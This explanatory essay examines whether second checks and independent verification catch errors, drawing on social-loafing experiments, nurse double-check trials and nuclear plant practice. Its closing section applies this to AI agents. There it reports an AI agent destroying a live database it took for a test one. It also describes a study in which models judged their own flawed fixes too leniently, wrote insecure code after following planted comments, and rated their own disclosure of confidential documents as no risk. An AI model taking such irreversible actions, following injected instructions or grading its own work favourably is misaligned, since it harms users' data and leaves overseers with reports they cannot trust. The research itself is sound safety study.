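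If the two actions are partly dependent, the analyst can make a quick estimate by giving each relevant factor a low, medium or high value. A factor with value a raises the verifier's miss rate from N to a + (1 − a)N. THERP uses the same formula, but here the analyst has to name the cause of each weight and can include more than one. Suppose, for illustration, that a shared procedure and a shared location each have a value of 0.05. With N = 0.1, the verifier's miss rate becomes 1 − 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.19. A more detailed version recalculates the probability of the second error from the changed conditions.

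An analyst who attributes part of the miss rate to a shared location can see what separating the two people might achieve, which makes the analysis more useful to a plant. The analysis still requires judgement. The data that the NRC collected for IDHEAS came from plant operations, simulators, experiments and other industries, but also included experts' estimates. Kichline and colleagues designed the method for successive actions in an accident, so using it for a routine verification extends it beyond its original purpose.

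In an experiment by Fosshage, a researcher at Sandia National Laboratories and Purdue University, observers performed concurrent verification, watching for errors in a simple assembly task that followed a checklist. An aid meant to help the observers had only a limited effect, but their chance of detecting an error varied with the type of error.

That result is a problem for any calculation that uses a single miss rate. Suppose that 27 of a performer's 30 errors are slips, which verifiers always catch, and 3 come from a wrong instruction, which they never catch. The average miss rate is 0.1, as in the simple argument at the start. But a second verifier who used the same instruction would also miss all 3 errors.

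## Whether people check less carefully when someone else also checks

Experiments give some idea of whether people relax enough to cancel the benefit of a second check. Psychologists call it social loafing when people put less effort into a shared task than into the same task done alone. They have looked for it in pairs monitoring the same automatic system, in people inspecting the same items one after another, and in people inspecting items after a robot.

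The experimenters measured up to three things, which are easy to confuse: how much each person looks, how many faults each person finds, and how many faults the pair finds. Suppose one person working alone finds 80% of faults, while each member of a pair checks less carefully and finds only 60%. If their misses are unrelated, the pair still finds 84% (1 − 0.4 × 0.4), more than the person working alone.

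### Why effort falls

Ringelmann reported in 1913 that people pulling a rope in pairs fell 7% short of their combined potential, and groups of eight fell 51% short. Poor coordination could explain some of that loss, but in 1974 Ingham and colleagues found that people also pulled less hard when they only believed that others were pulling with them. Karau and Williams combined the later experiments in a 1993 meta-analysis. According to Bertović's *Human Factors in Non-Destructive Testing (NDT)* (2016), they found that such loafing occurs across sexes and cultures, though it is somewhat weaker among women and in Eastern cultures.

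Karau and Williams explained loafing by what people expect their effort to achieve. Someone working alone tries hard if effort improves the result and the result matters to them. In a group, their work must also affect the group's result. Effort falls when nobody can identify who contributed what, because a person then gets neither credit nor blame. It also falls when a person's contribution seems unnecessary because a capable partner is already doing the job.

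A second check is dispensable almost by design, because it repeats work that someone else has done or is about to do. A verifier who believes the operator never picks the wrong valve has little reason to expect a check to change anything. But the same account predicts that people will work harder to make up for a weak partner when the result matters. Psychologists call this social compensation.

### Two people watching the same system

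Domeinski, Wagner, Schoebel and Manzey (2007) tested for loafing in a simulated control room. Participants did several tasks at once, including monitoring an automatic system and checking its decisions against the raw data. Some believed they were monitoring it alone, and others believed a crewmate was monitoring it too. Those who believed they had a crewmate made significantly fewer checks and were more likely to miss a system failure. The researchers did not compare a pair's combined performance with one person's, and people working alone did so well that a pair could hardly have done better.

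Cymek, Jahn and Manzey (2016), in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, compared how people check an automatic system when they work alone and when they believe a partner is also checking it. Their 36 participants, all but one of them students, ran a simulated chemical plant for 48 minutes. They ordered chemicals using mental arithmetic, exchanged coolant by opening and closing valves in sequence, and supervised an automatic system that diagnosed 144 conditions in reaction chambers. To check a diagnosis fully, a participant had to open two readings, starting within five seconds. Half the participants worked alone. The others met a partner who would supervise the same system from the next desk, behind a partition, and learned that only the team's result would count.

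People working alone fully checked 112 of the 144 diagnoses on average, and people with a partner checked 85, a quarter fewer. The number rose slightly during the session for those working alone and fell slightly for those with a partner. Pairs checked 125 diagnoses on average, counting every diagnosis that at least one member checked, which was not significantly more than the 112 for one person working alone.

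Cymek and colleagues went too far in concluding that sharing the task had not made the system more reliable. Two people who each kept up the solo rate and chose their checks independently would have covered about 137 diagnoses, so the pairs achieved about half of the possible gain. With so few participants, a real gain of 13 checks could easily fail to reach statistical significance. The automatic system also never failed during the experiment, so participants had no faults to find.

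Cymek's *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) covers all three measures in two experiments on a similar mix of tasks. One group of participants monitored the automatic system alone. A second group had a partner and expected the experimenters to evaluate only the team. A third group had a partner but expected individual feedback afterwards.

People who had a partner and did not expect individual feedback made significantly fewer checks and found 25% fewer failures than people working alone. As a pair, they did no better than one person. When people with a partner expected individual feedback, they checked and detected failures about as well as people working alone, so the pairs did better than one person.

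A 25% drop in the share of failures each person finds would not usually cancel the benefit of a partner. If one person alone found 70% of failures, partners who each found 52.5% would together find 77%, as long as their misses were unrelated. The advantage disappears only when people working alone find about 89% or more, or when both partners tend to miss the same failures. Participants who believe a failure is unlikely may well skip the same checks even if they never speak, so their misses may be related.

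### One inspector after another

Experiments on sequential inspection match independent verification more closely. Cymek and Manzey (2022) ran two, in which participants checked the quality of chemical products while doing two other tasks. In the first experiment, the second inspector did not see the first inspector's verdicts (blinding), and neither inspector reduced their checking. In the second experiment, the second inspector saw the verdicts of a highly reliable partner, made substantially fewer checks than people working alone, and found fewer of the defects. The first inspectors did not reduce their checking. In both experiments, the two inspectors together checked more products and found more defects than one person.

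Cymek (2024) notes in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* that the second inspectors, who checked a near-perfect partner less, put no extra effort into the parallel task for which they alone were responsible. Their reduced checking is therefore more likely to reflect a loss of motivation than a sensible decision to spend the time elsewhere.

Cymek then ran two experiments to see whether the same thing happens when inspectors have only one task. Participants searched 320 grainy images, made to resemble mammograms, for the letter E. One image in ten contained at least one E. The images were blurred except inside a small window that participants moved with the mouse, which let Cymek record how much of each image they searched and for how long. A colored frame warned them when they were taking too long.

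After exclusions, the blinded experiment had 60 participants and the second experiment had 57. In the second experiment, the second inspectors saw marks that supposedly came from their partner but were produced by a script. The marks were all correct for the first 240 images. The last 80 images had no marks, although they contained nine targets. The table gives the averages.

| Measure | Alone | First inspector | Second inspector | Pair together |
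|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blinded: share of the image searched | 88.6% | 89.5% | 87.5% | 97.7% |
| Blinded: targets found, out of 9 in each set of 80 images | 3.58 | 4.47 | 4.10 | 6.38 |
| Marks visible: share of the image searched | 88.7% | 91.3% | 87.3% | 98.5% |
| Marks visible: seconds spent per image | 7.6 | 8.9 | 7.0 | 16.0 |
| Marks visible: targets found, out of the last 9 | 3.21 | 4.00 | 3.05 | 6.06 |
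| Marks visible: false alarms in the whole session | 1.6 | 3.8 | 0.4 | 4.3 |

In the blinded experiment, neither inspector searched less or found significantly fewer targets than people working alone. The pair found 71% of the targets, and one person found 40%. Two people searching independently at that rate would find about 64% between them, so sharing the task did not reduce detection in this experiment.

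When the marks were visible, the second inspectors spent significantly less time on each image than the first inspectors. But they did not differ significantly from people working alone in time, area or targets found. This is not loafing by the usual definition, which compares shared work with solo work. The gap arose partly because the first inspectors spent longer than people working alone, though that difference narrowly missed statistical significance. They may have spent longer because they knew a colleague would see their marks.

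Cymek calculated the pair's score in the second experiment by combining the targets found by real first inspectors with those found by second inspectors who had seen the scripted marks rather than a real partner's. The real first inspectors found fewer than half of the targets. Someone who followed such a partner would have noticed the misses and might have worked harder, so the score of 6.06 is only a rough guide to how a real pair would do.

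People may not loaf at all when their partner performs poorly. In Bertović's experiments, participants inspected ultrasonic images of canister components for spent nuclear fuel. One group of second inspectors believed that a highly experienced colleague had gone first, and another group knew only that someone had. The earlier inspector had found just 66% of the defects. Being told of the colleague's experience did not change how many defects the second inspectors found, probably because they could see what the colleague had missed.

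Bertović also found that first inspectors who expected a second inspection tried as hard as people working alone. So none of the five sequential experiments showed any sign that the first person relaxed. This supports Swain and Guttmann's view that a performer is unlikely to become much more careless because someone will check the work afterwards. The support is indirect because the first person in these experiments was searching for defects rather than operating equipment.

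### Inspecting after a robot

Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, asked 42 students to look for defects in images of circuit boards. One group worked alone. The other received boards on which an industrial robot called Panda appeared to have already marked the defects, though the marks were scripted. Both groups saw the same 320 blurred images, which contained 96 defects, and moved a small window over each image to sharpen it. The robot's marks covered every defect in the first 240 images but missed five in the last 80.

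The two groups did not differ significantly in how much of each image they uncovered or how long they took. Both uncovered about nine-tenths of each image and spent about 19 seconds per image at first and 11 seconds by the end. But of the five defects that the robot missed, people working alone found 4.23 on average (missing 15%), while people following the robot found 3.30 (missing 34%).

Robot and person together still did much better than people working alone, who found about 80% of the defects. The robot marked 91 of the 96 defects, so if its partners left those marks in place, robot and person together found about 94, or 98%. A manager who looked only at that total would not see that more than twice as many of the robot's errors got past the human check as should have.

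The difference on the five defects is not firmly established. The reported p-value of 0.029 appears to be one-sided, and a two-sided test would give about 0.06, just above the usual threshold. The students had also signed up for one of two separately advertised studies, one on human–robot collaboration and one on visual inspection, so the groups may have differed from the start.

In an earlier experiment by Onnasch and Panayotidis (2020), people worked alone, with another person or with a robot to fill gift bags with colored cotton balls. Those working with a robot tended to report less effort, but their output was the same.

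### Looking without seeing

In the 2016 control-room experiment, people with a partner skipped checks. The students who followed the robot uncovered the defects on the screen but failed to notice them, which seems to be a different kind of lapse. Cymek and colleagues suggest that the students kept up the physical routine of searching but paid less attention to what they uncovered.

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) studied people working with an automated aid that sometimes gave wrong advice. Some participants opened the information that would have revealed the error but still missed it, and afterwards could not say what the information had been. Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens (2007) found that most pilots in their study looked at the display showing the autopilot's mode but did not notice that the mode was wrong for that stage of the flight.

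A supervisor can detect a skipped check from a missing visit or an unopened reading, but looking without seeing leaves no such trace. At a valve, the verifier would arrive on time, read the label, put a hand on the wheel and sign, and on camera the check would look proper. People may not notice that they are doing it, either. Both groups in the robot experiment said they had tried hard, done well and felt responsible for the task.

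The researchers in the robot experiment inferred that the students were inattentive, without measuring mental effort directly. They considered whether the students had searched too fast, but rejected this because the group working alone searched at a similar speed and found most of the defects. They propose testing the inattention explanation by recording brain activity in a later experiment.

### When faults are rare

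The students who followed the robot may also have missed defects because unmarked ones were rare. Before the robot made its first error, they had seen 240 images containing 72 defects, all already marked, while people working alone had been finding unmarked defects from the start. Searchers tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Researchers have documented this in baggage screening and in mammography, where only about 3 to 5 of every 1,000 screened women have cancer.

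People are more likely to miss a defect when defects are rare, even without a partner. Someone working alone on boards with almost no defects might have missed just as many of the last five, but the robot experiment did not include such a group. A reliable partner can therefore weaken a check both by making the second person's effort seem unnecessary and by leaving so few errors that the second person stops expecting any.

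A verifier in a plant encounters faults much less often than participants did in these experiments. At the estimated rate of 3 wrong switches per 1,000 choices, a verifier would check more than 300 switches on average before finding one error. In Cymek's letter searches, one image in ten contained a target, and pairs still missed about a third of the targets.

Airports counter the problem by inserting fake threats into X-ray images, so that screeners find something more often. Cymek suggests using fake targets similarly in other inspections, or training people on images that contain many targets. A plant cannot leave safety valves in the wrong position to keep its verifiers alert, but an instructor could misposition valves on training equipment. None of the experiments described here tested whether the effects of such training would carry over to real work.

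### Feedback, blinding and named responsibility

Individual feedback was the most effective of the remedies for pairs who monitor the same system. In the 2018 experiments, expecting it brought checking and detection back to about the level of people working alone. Manzey, Boehme and Schöbel (2013) had earlier found, according to Bertović, that expecting feedback reduced the effect of loafing on monitoring. Participants in the 2018 experiments expected the feedback only after the session, so they changed their behavior because they believed someone would look at their individual results, not because the feedback taught them anything.

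That is hard to reproduce in a plant. The experimenters knew about every failure and could count each one a participant missed, but a plant usually learns that a verifier missed an error only if someone later finds the equipment in the wrong position. To give verifiers real feedback, the plant would have to send a third person to recheck a sample of their work or test them on planted errors.

In both experiments that used blinding, second inspectors who could not see their partner's findings did not slacken. But in Cymek's letter searches, blinded pairs found only slightly more of the targets on the last 80 images than other pairs did (70% versus 67%). Second inspectors who saw their partner's marks also raised fewer false alarms than people working alone, and blinding seems to have removed that benefit.

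Separating a verifier from the performer is a weaker form of blinding than the laboratory kind. The blinded participants in the letter searches did not know their partners or how reliable they were. A verifier at a plant knows how reliable the colleagues on shift are and may see the performer's initials on the checklist. These conditions are close to those in which second inspectors reduced their effort most.

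Conte and Jacobs (1997) tested whether making people identifiable reduces loafing. Students checked transcripts containing 12 planted errors, some alone and some in a chain that could include another student, a faculty member or a computer. Those who worked alone made fewer errors. Students in chains loafed less when the researchers could identify their individual contributions. When a highly reliable checker had gone first, the second person spent less time and missed more errors, but this did not happen after a less reliable checker.

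Plants already identify who is responsible by having both the performer and the verifier sign. This may help, but a signature identifies someone only if an error is later found, and it does not record how carefully that person looked. Verifiers had signed for the valves that were in the wrong position. The students who followed the robot also said they felt responsible, so feeling responsible is not enough to keep someone's attention on the task.

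### Students and licensed operators

Most of these participants were students with no experience of the task, who had nothing to lose by missing a letter or a scratch on a circuit board. A licensed operator has years of training, signs for the work and knows that an error could disable a safety system. Karau and Williams predict that people loaf less when the result matters to them. In the Korean simulator experiment, students also corrected far fewer of their own errors than licensed operators did, which is some direct evidence that students are a poor substitute for operators.

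Other differences could make loafing more likely in a plant than in the laboratory. Laboratory participants know they are being studied, which makes loafing less likely, and their sessions lasted about 50 to 90 minutes. Operators repeat similar checks for years, often unobserved, on equipment that is almost always in the right position. Cymek and colleagues expect more loafing in real workplaces for reasons like these. In Robohub's *Do humans get lazier when robots help with tasks*, Cymek names the laboratory setting as the main limitation and calls for tests with skilled workers in their normal jobs.

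Workload could also matter. Loafing was clearest when participants had several tasks at once and much weaker when they only had to search images. The participants with several tasks resemble a control-room operator who glances at an indicator between other duties more than a verifier who goes out to check one valve. Cymek suggests workload as an explanation but points out that the experiments also differed in other ways.

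None of these experiments used nuclear plant operators. Bertović's participants came closest. They were 63 trainees, 12 researchers and 9 trainers in materials testing, and they worked on images from a nuclear application. However, they had no experience of evaluating such images, and they looked for flaws in metal rather than confirming the position of a valve. The size of the effect among licensed operators is therefore unknown, but the conditions that produced it in the laboratory, a trusted colleague and very few errors to find, are normal in a well-run plant.

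## Whether two checkers find more errors than one

Whether or not checkers relax, a plant that wants to protect valves A and B needs to know whether sending a verifier helps at all, and whether a verifier who works alone finds more errors than one who stands beside the operator. Few studies address both questions, and many that compare two checkers with one do not record whether the second was independent.

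### Comparisons outside hospitals

McMullan, Urwin and colleagues (2023), in *Are two-person checks more effective than one-person checks for safety critical tasks*, searched six databases for studies that measured two-person checking in high-consequence industries other than healthcare. They found only nine, most of fair quality. Two concerned aviation, three concerned chemical manufacturing, and four were psychology experiments on proofreading and visual search. Two people did not detect errors better than one in any of the nine studies.

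This is weaker evidence against second checks than it sounds. Human Reliability's *Checking, checks, second checks, double checks and independent checks*, an article by a consultancy, adds that most of the studies used small samples of university students. None published a calculation of how many participants it needed. (The consultancy used an AI model to help summarize the research, and an earlier version of the article cited a paper on checking in the nuclear industry that does not exist, so its details need some caution.)

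A small study can miss the benefit of a second checker because the likely gain is modest. Suppose one person finds 70% of errors and a pair finds 80%. If each person or pair faced a single error, researchers would need almost 300 people working alone and almost 300 pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would need fewer if everyone faced many errors, but finding no difference among a few dozen students would still be weak evidence that pairs do no better.

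The three chemical studies probably aren't new evidence either. Human Reliability's description of them closely matches the social loafing experiments in simulated chemical plants, and the review probably includes some of those experiments. Cymek notes that two-person teams in the aviation studies found no more autopilot failures than individuals did. The researchers suspected that team members had put in less effort, but they had not measured effort.

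In all five of these studies, people monitored the same system at the same time, unlike a checker who visits a valve after the operator has left. Cymek and Manzey's sequential inspection experiments are closer to that situation, and in them pairs found more defects than one person. These experiments almost certainly were not among the nine studies in the review, since none of the nine found an advantage.

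The review therefore shows that industries adopted two-person checks without testing them properly. In *Check Mate*, Watson and Sides likewise criticize high-hazard industries in general for trusting two-person and independent checks despite a lack of supporting evidence.

### Two nurses checking a dose

Hospitals have produced many more direct comparisons of one checker with two. Nurses give thousands of doses, and an observer can compare each one with the written order. A double check of a dose resembles a valve check because the second nurse confirms that the drug and the amount match a document.

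Koyama and colleagues (2020), in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, reviewed 13 studies and rated three of them good. Only two of the three compared error rates. One found significantly fewer errors with double-checking and the other found no significant difference, so the reviewers concluded that the evidence was insufficient. In *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers*, the Institute for Safe Medication Practices agreed that good studies were lacking, but argued that hospitals should still use independent double-checks judiciously.

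Most of the individual results favor two people, though each has a flaw that could explain the difference. In a 1992 trial by Kruse and colleagues, covering 129,234 doses on geriatric wards, nurses made 2.12 errors per 1,000 doses with double-checking and 2.98 without it, but the researchers relied on voluntary reports for some kinds of error. In a 2016 insulin trial by Modic and colleagues, the benefit was no longer significant once the analysis allowed for differences between nurses. The researchers also counted errors from anonymous self-reports where two nurses checked and from patient records where one did, so nurses who forgot or concealed errors would have made double-checking look better.

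The good-quality study that found no significant difference is a simulation by Douglass and colleagues (2018), in which 43 pairs of nurses treated a mock patient. The researchers planted a wrong dose and a wrong drug. When the procedure called for a double-check, 33% of the pairs caught the wrong dose and 100% caught the wrong drug, compared with 9% and 54% when it called for a single check. Koyama and colleagues estimate that double-checking could have done anything from slightly lowering the odds of catching the wrong dose to making them nearly 28 times as high, so the result does not show that the second nurse made no difference. The two groups also handled different drugs, and nurses may be more careful with insulin, which the double-checking group used.

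Westbrook and colleagues found that a rule requiring independent checks can produce checks that are rarely independent. They observed 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses on the wards of a children's hospital in Sydney. Their study distinguished independent checks from primed ones, in which the first nurse's words or behavior influence the second, for example when one holds up a syringe and names the drug inside. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a later review, uses the same distinction. Hospital policy required an independent double-check for 3,563 of the doses. Nurses double-checked 94% of these, but only 36 of the checks, or 1%, were independent.

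Where the policy required a double-check, nurses made about 72 errors per 100 doses with a double-check and 71 without. These rates are high because the researchers counted departures from the hospital's procedures as well as wrong drugs and doses. Primed checks therefore seem not to have reduced errors, although the comparison group was only the 231 doses with an incomplete check or none. There were only 36 independent checks, too few to evaluate. Nurses could also choose to double-check other doses. They made 29 errors per 100 doses when they did and 37 when they did not. They may have recognized which doses needed a second look, or the nurses who asked for help may already have been more careful.

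The performer at River Bend primed the verifier in the same way by pointing out the switches. If plants record such checks as independent, they will overstate how much independent checking they do.

The best comparison of one nurse with two is a randomized trial of 82 nurses from two children's hospitals, published in March 2026 as *Is independent double checking superior to single checking*. Pairs of nurses worked through 41 two-hour simulations, using single checks for some sets of medication and independent double-checks for others, in random order. They had 640 opportunities to detect a planted error, and the table shows the share they detected. The last column gives the share two nurses would detect if each did as well as a nurse working alone and their misses were unrelated.

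| Nurses | Single check | Independent double-check | Two unrelated single checks (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 66.3% | 77.7% | 88.6% |
| Less than five years' experience | 73.0% | 67.0% | 92.7% |
| More experienced | 63.2% | 82.5% | 86.5% |

Overall, the second nurse reduced the share of missed errors by a third, from 33.7% to 22.3%. That is about half the reduction expected if the two checks were statistically independent. In Yang and Park's formula, it corresponds to a weight of about 0.49, close to the high level of dependence that Swain and Guttmann assumed without data. The match is partly luck, because the figure combines the effects of nurses missing the same errors and of nurses trying less hard.

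The trial did find reduced effort among early-career nurses, who detected 26% more errors when they checked alone than when they were the first of two checkers. This conflicts with the sequential inspection experiments, in which the first person never reduced their effort. Those experiments mostly used people with no experience of the task, while these nurses were doing a simulated version of their own job. The result therefore weakens the case that a performer will stay careful when a verifier will check the work afterwards, at least for newer staff.

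The difference between the two groups of nurses is less certain than the overall result. When they worked alone, early-career nurses found more errors than experienced ones, which is hard to explain and may be chance. If so, the trial overstates how much more the experienced nurses gained from a partner. Checking with a partner took about five extra minutes for each set of medication.

A second check can also fail because it leaves out the step that contains the error. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, a study of emergency teams treating simulated patients, describes 29 errors that nurses could still have caught at the double-check. All 29 reached the patient. In 14 cases, the nurses checked the incorrect step but did not notice the error. In the other 15, they apparently never checked that step. Closer attention would not have helped in those 15 cases, but a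 fuller list of things to check might have.

### Working apart or together

In *Independent versus collaborative double-checking for errors on a simulated rail control task*, McMullan, Aryal and colleagues (2025) directly compared the two methods. In a 32-minute simulation, 198 participants worked in pairs, mainly to identify trains that were on the wrong route. Participants identified these trains more accurately when they checked independently than when they checked collaboratively.

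This supports DOE's argument that a verifier should not adopt the performer's view. But the experiment compared two ways of using a pair, so it cannot show that either is better than one person. Independent pairs could have done better only because working together made people less accurate than they would have been alone. A stronger experiment would give the same task to single checkers, collaborating pairs and independent pairs.

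The direction of the result is more useful to a plant than the size of the effect. Watching trains for half an hour requires frequent decisions, whereas a verifier at a plant may visit one valve hours after the operator has left. The experiment tested independent judgement within a single session, so it did not test the separation in time that independent verification normally adds.

McMullan and colleagues also compared matching tasks with tasks that required critical analysis and assimilation, in which people have to combine information and reach a judgement. Participants were more accurate at matching. At valve A, comparing the label with the procedure is matching, while working out whether the procedure names the right valve for today's job is analysis. A verifier is therefore likely to be better at finding the operator's slips than the planner's mistakes.

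Some figures from nuclear simulators are consistent with this. *Which Human Performance Tools Work and Which Ones Don't?* (Paradies, 2019) reproduces a compilation by Ray Panko, who studies spreadsheet errors at the University of Hawaii. In that compilation, nuclear workers in a simulator exercise detected about 66% of errors in carrying out actions and none of their misdiagnoses.

Interruptions made no detectable difference to performance in the rail experiment, but the participants were looking for errors rather than operating equipment. An interrupted operator may forget a step or return to the wrong valve, so the result doesn't contradict the advice to use STAR after an interruption.

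Medical evidence for independent checking is weaker than the strong advice suggests. In Douglass's simulation, nurses caught both planted errors more often when their double-check was independent than when it was primed, but that comparison split an already small group. Koyama and colleagues write that any priming can substantially reduce the chance of detection, but they cite the final edition of Swain's handbook for nuclear plants. A plant that cites hospital practice in support of independence may therefore be relying partly on the nuclear industry's own assumptions.

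Checkers can work more independently than they do in most plants. In a comment on Paradies's article, Bill Brown, who has researched human error for the NRC, quotes a procedure from a 1995 NRC report on radiation therapy. One person sets the machine's coordinates from the prescription. Two checkers who have not seen the prescription each record the coordinates they find. Someone then compares the two records with each other and with the prescription. If anything differs, the process starts again.

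A plant could adapt this by giving the verifier a list of valves without their required positions. The verifier would record each valve's position, and a supervisor would compare the record with the procedure. The verifier could still use DOE's preferred method, trying the handwheel in the closing direction, because it doesn't depend on knowing the required position. A verifier who skipped the visit would have to guess, although an experienced one could guess the usual positions quite well. Paradies replied to Brown that such routines help but that people still grow complacent and fill in the form without looking, so plants would need to audit the routines often.

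### Evaluations inside nuclear plants

These checks are some of the industry's human performance tools. Solberg and Kwei-Narh describe twelve that plants regularly use in maintenance outages, including briefings before a job, marking off completed steps, repeating back spoken instructions, self-checking and peer-checking. If a plant introduces several tools at once and errors fall, nobody can tell which tool reduced them.

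The fullest evaluation comes from HUMAX, a Nordic project on maintenance work. Its researchers carried out three case studies at Nordic plants and surveyed human performance experts around the world. In their final report, Oedewald and colleagues concluded that it may be difficult to prove any measurable improvement in nuclear safety indicators. They found reports of other benefits, such as fewer workplace injuries and less rework.

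In *The expected and experienced benefits of Human performance tools*, an interim report by Oedewald, Skjerve and colleagues, maintenance staff had a fairly positive view of the tools when they saw them as a way to support good work rather than to control workers. Staff also mentioned more rigorous work practices and better shared knowledge of tasks and risks. Many said that the tools took a lot of time. A strong focus on the tool could also draw attention away from the job, and some workers felt awkward or ashamed when using one. These opinions are useful evidence about how the tools fit into daily work, but they cannot establish how many errors the tools prevent.

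According to the interim report, Nordic plants had used many of these practices long before they introduced formal programs, and workers asked why managers were now promoting them under a new name. A comparison of error rates before and after a program would therefore measure the effect of the label, the training and the extra supervision, rather than the difference between plants that check and plants that don't.

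EPRI's *Human Performance* (2007), a guide for operators of fossil-fuel power stations, makes a much stronger claim about the nuclear industry's experience. It treats the tools as proven because the number of significant events recorded by the NRC fell from 2.38 per reactor unit in 1985 to 0.03 in 1999. However, the timing doesn't show that the tools caused the fall. The NRC had required checks by a second person since 1980, before the fall began, and INPO published its course reference on human performance in 2002, after it had ended. Plants taught STAR and other tools in the years between, so these may well have contributed, but plants also changed their equipment, procedures and training over the same period.

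Paradies, whose company sells training on preventing human error, wrote that he could find no project testing the nuclear tools as a set. For about half of them, he found no research showing that they work. He thought that following procedures and marking off completed steps were fairly well proven. The University of Aberdeen's *Operational checks* describes a doctoral project on how well independent verification and peer-checking work under different conditions. Its researchers intend the project to fill gaps in knowledge about peer-checking in high-risk industry.

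### The limits of event data

Plants keep extensive records of what goes wrong, but comparing events with and without a second check would not settle whether the second check helps, partly because the records can leave out the errors that verifiers catch. If a verifier reports that a valve is wrongly open and it is then shut, the plant may record only a completed verification. If the verifier misses the open valve and the pump then fails, the plant will write a report that mentions the failed check. Event reports therefore show many checks that failed and almost none that worked.

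Counting the errors that verifiers catch would help, but such counts can mislead too. Koyama and colleagues cite a program that enforced double-checking for children having scans. After it was introduced, the number of intercepted errors that staff reported fell from four a month to one. Nurses may have been making fewer errors, or the second checkers may have been missing more of them, and we can't tell which without an independent count of all errors.

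A second problem is that plants assign checks to the tasks where errors are most likely or most serious, which can distort a comparison. The Sydney hospital did this too. Its nurses made about 72 errors per 100 doses where the policy required a double-check and about 35 per 100 where the check was optional. The rate was probably higher for required checks because the policy covered medication that was harder to prepare, not because a second nurse led to more errors. A plant would face the same difficulty if it compared its verified and unverified valve operations.

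Comparing a plant with its own past avoids that problem but creates others. Plants often add a check after an incident, and incidents tend to follow an unusually bad run, so performance would probably improve somewhat even if the new check did nothing. Staff may also start reporting errors differently. If a new program encourages workers to admit small errors, recorded errors can rise while the real number falls.

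Serious events are also now too rare to show moderate improvements. At 0.03 significant events per unit per year, 100 units would have about three a year. If a new verification method halved that number, the industry would need roughly 16 years of records from before the change and 16 from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Minor errors are more common, but plants record them less consistently and, as Israel found, report only some of them.

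Hospital data have similar weaknesses. Patient Safety Solutions describes a study by Konwinski and colleagues in a children's intensive care unit, where independent double-checks of high-risk drugs averaged 9.7 minutes and single checks 1.94 minutes. The rate of reported medication events was no lower with double-checks. That is a good reason to question the extra time, but staff can report only the errors they notice. Better checking could produce more reports if two nurses notice an error that one would have missed.

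Experiments avoid most of these problems because the researchers introduce the errors and know how many there are. A plant could do the same on training equipment and randomly assign crews to have one checker, two working together or two working apart. It could also test checking methods on low-risk valves during normal operation, if a third person recorded the valves' positions before anyone corrected them.

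## AI agents that check their own actions

An AI agent is an AI model that takes actions through software tools, such as running commands or changing files. Like a plant operator, an agent can act on the wrong one of two things that look alike. Developers often have agents check their own work because it takes little effort. By nuclear standards, such a check is useful but does not count as independent verification. Experiments with AI models mostly support that view, although self-checks are much stronger when they include a test or a reading of the system's actual state.

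### STAR before a deletion

Suppose a developer asks an agent to delete orders-test, a copy of a shop's live database, orders-live. The two databases contain the same tables. If nobody can restore a deleted database, the deletion is a critical step. The agent can follow STAR much as an operator does at valve A.

| Step | Operator shutting valve A | Agent deleting orders-test |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | Pauses before touching the valve | Holds back the delete command instead of running it in a batch with others |
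| Think | States the expected result and plans for a surprise | Restates the request and predicts that orders-test will disappear while orders-live keeps taking orders |
| Act | Reads the label, compares it with the instruction, then turns the handwheel | Asks the server for the database's name and the time of its latest order, compares both with the request, then deletes that database |
| Review | Compares the gauge with the prediction | Lists the remaining databases and confirms that orders-live still takes orders |

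An agent can restate the request and predict the result without learning anything new about the database. Asking the server for the time of the latest order gives the agent an answer that does not depend on its own assumptions.

If the agent means to delete orders-test but copies the identifier of orders-live from the next line of a list, it has made a slip, and comparing the command with the request is enough to catch it. If the agent wrongly believes that everything on the server is test data, it has made a mistake. When it checks itself, it restates the goal, predicts that no customer will notice, and finds nothing wrong. Only a fact from the server, such as an order placed four seconds ago, is likely to expose the mistake.

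According to the Russian news report *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026), Claude Opus 5 made a similar error in July 2026. It mistook a live database for a test one and destroyed it, and backups recovered only part of the data.

### The argument from nuclear practice

The case against counting an agent's self-check as independent verification has four steps:

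1. A self-check catches slips better than mistakes.
2. An agent's self-check uses the same model that chose the action. It usually also uses the same context, meaning the instructions, earlier reasoning and command results that the model has in front of it.
3. The check therefore tends to share the error.
4. So it should not count as independent verification.

The claim about slips and mistakes rests mainly on reasoning about the two valves, since the simulator data support it only weakly. The claim matters a great deal for agents because the incidents described below all look like mistakes rather than slips.

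Developers usually build agents to check their actions with the same model and context that produced them, though they could build them differently. Coding agents often write a change and then review it in the same conversation. This is simple to set up and saves computation because the model does not have to process the conversation again.

Experiments are needed to determine whether an agent repeats its original error when it checks its own action. It could do so because the context already contains a false belief, such as a note that the server holds only test data, or because the model lacks the knowledge to recognize the error. A developer can remove the false belief by having the same model check the action in a fresh context, but this does not supply missing knowledge.

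DOE's definition of independent verification requires a separate person, so the conclusion follows even if the check shares few errors with the action it checks. But a definition written for plant operators is a poor reason to restrict software. If agents caught their own errors as well as a separate checker would, the distinction would make no practical difference.

### Leniency in the same conversation

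*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models judge their own actions too leniently. Models wrote fixes for real software problems and rated how likely each fix was to be correct. A model sometimes rated a fix in the conversation where it had written it, and sometimes in a new conversation where the fix appeared in a user message. The researchers ran the software's own tests to find out which fixes worked.

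In a new conversation, the model rated a working fix higher than a failed one about 99% of the time. That fell to 92% when it rated the fix in the original conversation, and to 89% when it wrote the fix and the rating in a single reply. Ratings rose most for failed fixes, which are the ones a check is meant to catch.

In one setting, models had followed planted comments in the code and written fixes with security flaws. They were five times as likely to approve such a fix when they judged it as their own earlier output. In more extreme cases, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of disclosing confidential documents as 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but as 0 when it had just disclosed them itself.

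Telling the model who had written the fix made little difference, but the model was more lenient when the fix appeared in the conversation as something it had already done. This resembles DOE's concern about verifiers who watch the operator work. More reasoning did not consistently reduce the leniency. Khullar and colleagues used short, simple tasks, so the effect could be larger or smaller in an hours-long agent session.

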